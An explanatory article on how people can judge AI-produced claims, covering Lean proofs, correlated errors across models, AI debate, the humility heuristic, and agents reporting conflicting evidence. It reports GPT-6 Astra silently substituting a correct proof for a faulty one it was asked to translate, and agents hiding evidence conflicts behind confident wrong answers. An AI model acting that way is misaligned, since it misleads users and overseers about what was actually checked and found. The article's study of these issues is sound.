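A Lean proof also doesn't show that the formal statement means what the person thinks it means. Lean would accept a proof that every even number that is also odd is the sum of two primes, because there are no such numbers. In a real case, an impossible condition like this could be hard to spot in a long chain of definitions. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An expert still has to check the statement, but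 the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The expert could translate it back into ordinary language without having seen the original problem, and someone else could compare the translation with the original.

A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a translation into Lean, the model instead produced a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

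Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean code proves something weaker. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

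Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, once experts have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper can't rely on it for that, because Lean may never have checked the estimate.

A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". SiliconANGLE reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about.

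When there is no machine check, a layperson can ask whether experts have looked for errors and found none, but this is evidence only if the experts can see the work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in a small space, and released it for experts to examine. It also said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists studied it. If a year passes without anyone outside the committee reporting an error, that will be evidence that the first proof is correct, but not the second, unless OpenAI has released it by then.

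### Agreement among AI systems

Most questions can't be settled by formal proof, and people often ask a second chatbot instead. Its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the two systems learned from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

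Suppose several systems each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. In the last column of the table, half of each system's errors are on questions that every system gets wrong, and the other half are independent.

| | Chance of being right if errors are independent | Chance of being right if half the errors are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system's answer | 90% | 90% |
| Two systems agree | 98.8% | 94.2% |
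| Five systems agree | 99.998% | 93.5% |

When AI systems share errors, five that agree are slightly less likely to be right than two that agree. The systems always agree on the questions they all get wrong, but adding more systems makes it more likely that at least one will disagree on the other questions. A person who keeps asking new chatbots will therefore become more confident for no good reason.

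A calculation, a database or a specialist is less likely than a second AI system to share the first system's mistakes, but a second system can still help by finding something that a person can check. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they feared a mistranslation in the Navier–Stokes proof and asked it to point out any. Its agreement was weak evidence, because they had told it what they suspected. But it also named the lines of code that used five derivatives instead of four, which anyone who reads Lean can check.

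### Debate before a human judge

In an AI debate, two systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws that they couldn't find alone, by having each system point out the other's. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

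That setting was favourable, since the answer was in the text and the judges had no stake in it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people with strong beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judged factual claims after a debate between two AI systems, and others after talking to a single AI adviser. Debate made judgements more accurate, by 4 to 10 percentage points depending on the topic, and made confidence match accuracy better. It thus seems to help biased judges, though those with the most to correct seem to benefit less. On COVID-19, judges with mainstream views gained as much as 15.2 points, while sceptics who had started out wrong gained 4.7.

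The human judges in this study were right about 70% of the time. If an adviser is known to be right on 90% of similar questions, following its advice will produce more correct answers than judging a debate with 70% accuracy. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how accurate the adviser is, or when the adviser may be arguing for a side that someone else chose.

In a debate between two AI systems, the judge may reward the more persuasive system instead of the one that is right. If both systems have learned the same falsehood, neither will challenge it. Judges can reduce the first problem by looking up the facts the two sides disagree on and giving little weight to the rest.

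### Advisers that admit ignorance

The adviser's behaviour is another clue. Skipper argues in *The Humility Heuristic* that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. In his example, a journalist asks a foreign minister whether a country has weapons of mass destruction and whether a certain policy would work. The minister says she doesn't know enough to answer the first question, and answers "yes" to the second. The journalist should trust that "yes" a little more because of the first answer.

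Skipper states the rule in terms of probability. Let Tp mean that the adviser asserts a claim p, and Hq that the adviser admits not knowing whether some other claim q is true. Then

P(p | Tp and Hq) > P(p | Tp)

He proves that this follows from three conditions. Someone who admits ignorance about q must be less likely to assert p when p is false. The admission must not be evidence against p, and it must not make the adviser less likely to assert p. To see why these are enough, note that the chance that an asserted claim is false is

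P(not p | Tp) = P(Tp | not p) × P(not p) / P(Tp)

The admission lowers the first term without raising the second or lowering the divisor, so an asserted claim is less likely to be false.

The rule doesn't determine how much trust should rise. Suppose that half of all advisers are candid and right in 95% of their assertions, while the other half bluff and are right in 70%. Both kinds make the same number of assertions. When asked a hard question, candid advisers admit ignorance 60% of the time and bluffers 10%. After one admission, the chance that the adviser is candid rises from 50% to 86%, and the chance that its next assertion is right rises from 82.5% to 91%. If bluffers admitted ignorance as often as candid advisers, an admission wouldn't change either probability.

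Skipper allows that admitting ignorance doesn't always show honesty elsewhere. A pupil who can't translate a French sentence has to admit it when the teacher asks, and someone else may admit ignorance only where it isn't embarrassing. AI systems call for further care because a developer can make a system say "I'm not sure" more often without making its other answers any better.

### Whether AI agents report conflicting evidence

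An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web and running code. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested whether agents tell users when the evidence conflicts. They chose tasks on which the underlying model started with a confident but wrong belief that the evidence could contradict. When an agent's final answer was wrong, they checked whether it had acknowledged any uncertainty. They then repeated the tasks with an added instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table gives the results for one set of research questions.

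| Model in the agent | Wrong answers that admitted uncertainty | With the added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

Without the instruction, a user would have had almost no warning of the GPT-5 agent's mistakes. Across all agents and tasks, the most accurate agents tended to admit uncertainty least often when they were wrong. With the instruction, the GPT-5 agent's accuracy also fell from 30.1% to 23.2%, although Sun and colleagues did not test whether that drop could be due to chance.

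The higher rates are less encouraging than they look, because this measure covers only wrong answers. An agent that expressed doubt about everything would score 100%. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right and expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers. If it also doubts 10% of its right answers, 84% of the answers it doesn't doubt are right. If it doubts 60% of its right answers, that figure is 70%, the same as its overall accuracy, so its doubts are useless. A user can find out which case is closer by logging the agent's doubts along with its answers.

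Agents also tended to find the relevant evidence early. Mentions of the conflicting answers were most common in the first tenth of a run, so a user who reads the record of the run may find a conflict that the final answer omits. But a system's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

### How people react when a system abstains

A system can decline to answer instead of expressing doubt. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group's AI adviser always made a recommendation. The other group read that their adviser would give advice only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it showed "No advice available." The researchers measured how often people switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups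 received advice.

| Participants | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-described experts more willing to take advice. Other participants became slightly less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest.

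The comparison group also differed in that its adviser recommended a second good option where the abstaining adviser stayed silent, even to people who had already chosen a good one. Experts may have lost patience with these needless corrections, in which case abstention only spared them an annoyance.

Each decision had two equally good options, so some participants who refused the advice lost nothing. The researchers had picked the two silent decisions at random, so the adviser's silence carried no information about when it was likely to be wrong. The silence still changed how readily people took its advice.
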